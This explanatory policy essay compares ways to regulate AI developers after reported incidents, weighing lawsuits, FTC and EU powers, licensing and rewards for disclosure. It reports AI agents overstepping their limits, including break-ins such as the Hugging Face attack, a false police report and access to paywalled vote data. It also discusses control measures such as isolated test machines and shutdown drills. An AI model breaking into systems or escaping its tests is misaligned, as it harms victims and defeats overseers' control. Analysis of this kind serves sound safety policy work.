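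### The FTC and the advocacy groups

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC normally keeps an investigation confidential until it brings or settles a case, so the confirmation reveals little about how far this one has got. An investigation does not mean that any company broke the law. Federal law bans unfair or deceptive practices, much as California's does. For a first violation of that general ban, the FTC can usually obtain an order but not a civil penalty. A company that violates the order can face very large penalties, as Facebook did.

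Four advocacy groups went further than Bonta on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, including a false report to Philadelphia's police and access to paywalled Georgia vote data. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

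Unlike Bonta, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it accepted staff time spent responding to a practice as a loss. Even if the groups can show such a loss, a judge may be reluctant to stop five companies' research because of a few known incidents. An order to isolate test machines would be easier to justify and enforce.

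### The careless company that has been lucky

Most lawsuits begin after somebody has suffered harm. In a hypothetical example, a careless developer that never checks whether its test machines are offline has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year, and a careful developer has a 2% chance. The careless developer would have a 73% chance of getting through three years without an incident, and the careful one 94%. If half of all developers were careless, three years without an incident would reduce the chance that a particular developer was careless only from 50% to 44%. A government that waited for harm would therefore have little idea which companies to worry about.

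The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits work best when companies understand their risks better than officials do. They work badly when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when its victims are unlikely to sue. Frontier developers know more about their own systems than any regulator, which favors lawsuits, but a bad enough cyberattack could cause more damage than a developer could pay for. Victims also cannot sue over break-ins they have not noticed, such as some of those Claude carried out.

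| Power | What officials need before acting | Effect on a careless but lucky developer |
|---|---|---|
| Suit for damages or nuisance | Harm, or a serious enough threat of it | Little, unless a whistleblower reveals the danger |
| Fine for breaking a published promise | Proof of the broken promise | Possible without harm, but someone has to find out |
| EU market restriction | A suspected breach of the AI Act, or serious concern about a severe risk | Possible without harm; weaker for unreleased models |
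| Australia's planned regulator | Not yet settled | Depends on whether it can inspect |
| Licence for dangerous tests | The developer must first prove its controls | Stops the tests until the controls pass |

The EU has the strongest existing powers. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask its developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses risks the 3% fine. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to secure them adequately, so the Commission can act before a theft occurs.

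Taking a model off the market is less useful when the danger comes from an unreleased research model. The act largely exempts research and testing before a model's release, though the voluntary Code of Practice covers more of this work. One of the two models in OpenAI's July test was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Commission could restrict the other model, or threaten to restrict OpenAI's other products if it found breaches in them, but it would then be policing the company's research only indirectly, through its power over products on the market.

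Australia has yet to settle the details of its planned regulator, including which companies it will cover. A regulator that only receives reports would not find out about careless practices that had not yet caused an incident. With the power to inspect, it might find a lapse such as an open connection before it led to one. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in Australia, so inspection would probably depend on the company's consent, which it would have reason to give in return for access to Australian customers.

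A licence requires the developer to show that it is ready before work starts. Under a narrow version, a company would need permission to run hacking tests on models with their safeguards removed. To get it, the company would show an inspector the failed connection attempts, a successful shutdown drill and the name of the person authorised to stop a run. A company that could not show all three would not be allowed to start the tests, however good its record.

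Nuclear regulators already act on serious lapses even when no accident results. In March 1987, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff. The regulator also fined the owner $1.25 million, but losing two years of electricity sales must have cost far more.

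Evidence from ordinary workplaces also favours checking before anyone gets hurt. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (David Levine and colleagues, 2012) found that workplaces California's safety agency picked at random for inspection had 9.4% fewer injuries than similar workplaces it did not inspect. Because the agency chose at random, it inspected workplaces that had merely been lucky as well as those with bad records.

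Licensing has serious drawbacks. Officials can approve something dangerous, as American regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. They can also delay useful work, which is especially harmful here because developers test models partly to discover their dangers. A company waiting for a licence could remain unaware of a risk, or run the same test informally under another name. The United States would also need many more qualified officials than it has.

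A licence would also have to lapse after an escape, because OpenAI's repaired package store passed its connection tests. The developer would regain the licence only after explaining what its agents were doing. Developers currently decide for themselves when to pause and resume training, without needing a regulator's approval. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it six days later, on 1 October.

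### Punishment and candour

The main objection to heavier punishment is that companies will disclose less. California's suit gives this objection some support. NPR notes that the state drew on OpenAI's disclosures, and the figure of 80 came from what the company told the attorney general. Google kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins until a newspaper reported them, and the state's suit does not name Google. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that publishing a long technical report would help plaintiffs.

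Bonta answers that OpenAI was not open enough. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and in September it published a framework that promised to err on the side of transparency, according to Reuters. If Bonta is right, the suit punishes secrecy as well as poor security, and the lesson for other developers is to cooperate. They may not draw that lesson if they see only that the company with the most published evidence was sued.

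A law can reward prompt reporting. Under a long-standing policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency, a company can avoid the part of a penalty based on the violation's seriousness if it finds the problem through its own routine checks, reports it within 21 days and generally fixes it within 60. A company that finds the problem by chance can still have that part reduced by 75%. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify, and the agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. A similar policy for AI developers would reward searches like the one Anthropic made in July, and companies that never look for problems would have no advantage over those that do.

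Halving the fine for lapses that developers report may not be enough to make them report. Suppose a developer discovers a lapse that carries a $600 million fine and thinks officials have a 10% chance of finding out if it says nothing. Concealing the lapse would cost it $60 million on average, while reporting it would cost $300 million. Raising the fine would not help, because both amounts would rise in proportion. The discount would have to exceed 90%, or the law would have to punish concealment separately. If the fine for a reported lapse stayed at $300 million, the total penalty for a concealed one would have to exceed $3 billion. If better protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 40%, that threshold would fall to $750 million.

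Personal liability may work better than such enormous fines. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers while the FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at the company. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the theft secret for about a year. In 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a crime. He was convicted for hiding the breach, not for failing to prevent it. AI law should make the same distinction, so that engineers can report an escaped agent without fear of punishment and executives who bury the report are personally liable.

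A reduced fine should not reduce the compensation a developer owes. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, the company has to pay for repairs whether the developer reports the break-in within a day or after three months, although a prompt report may keep the bill smaller.
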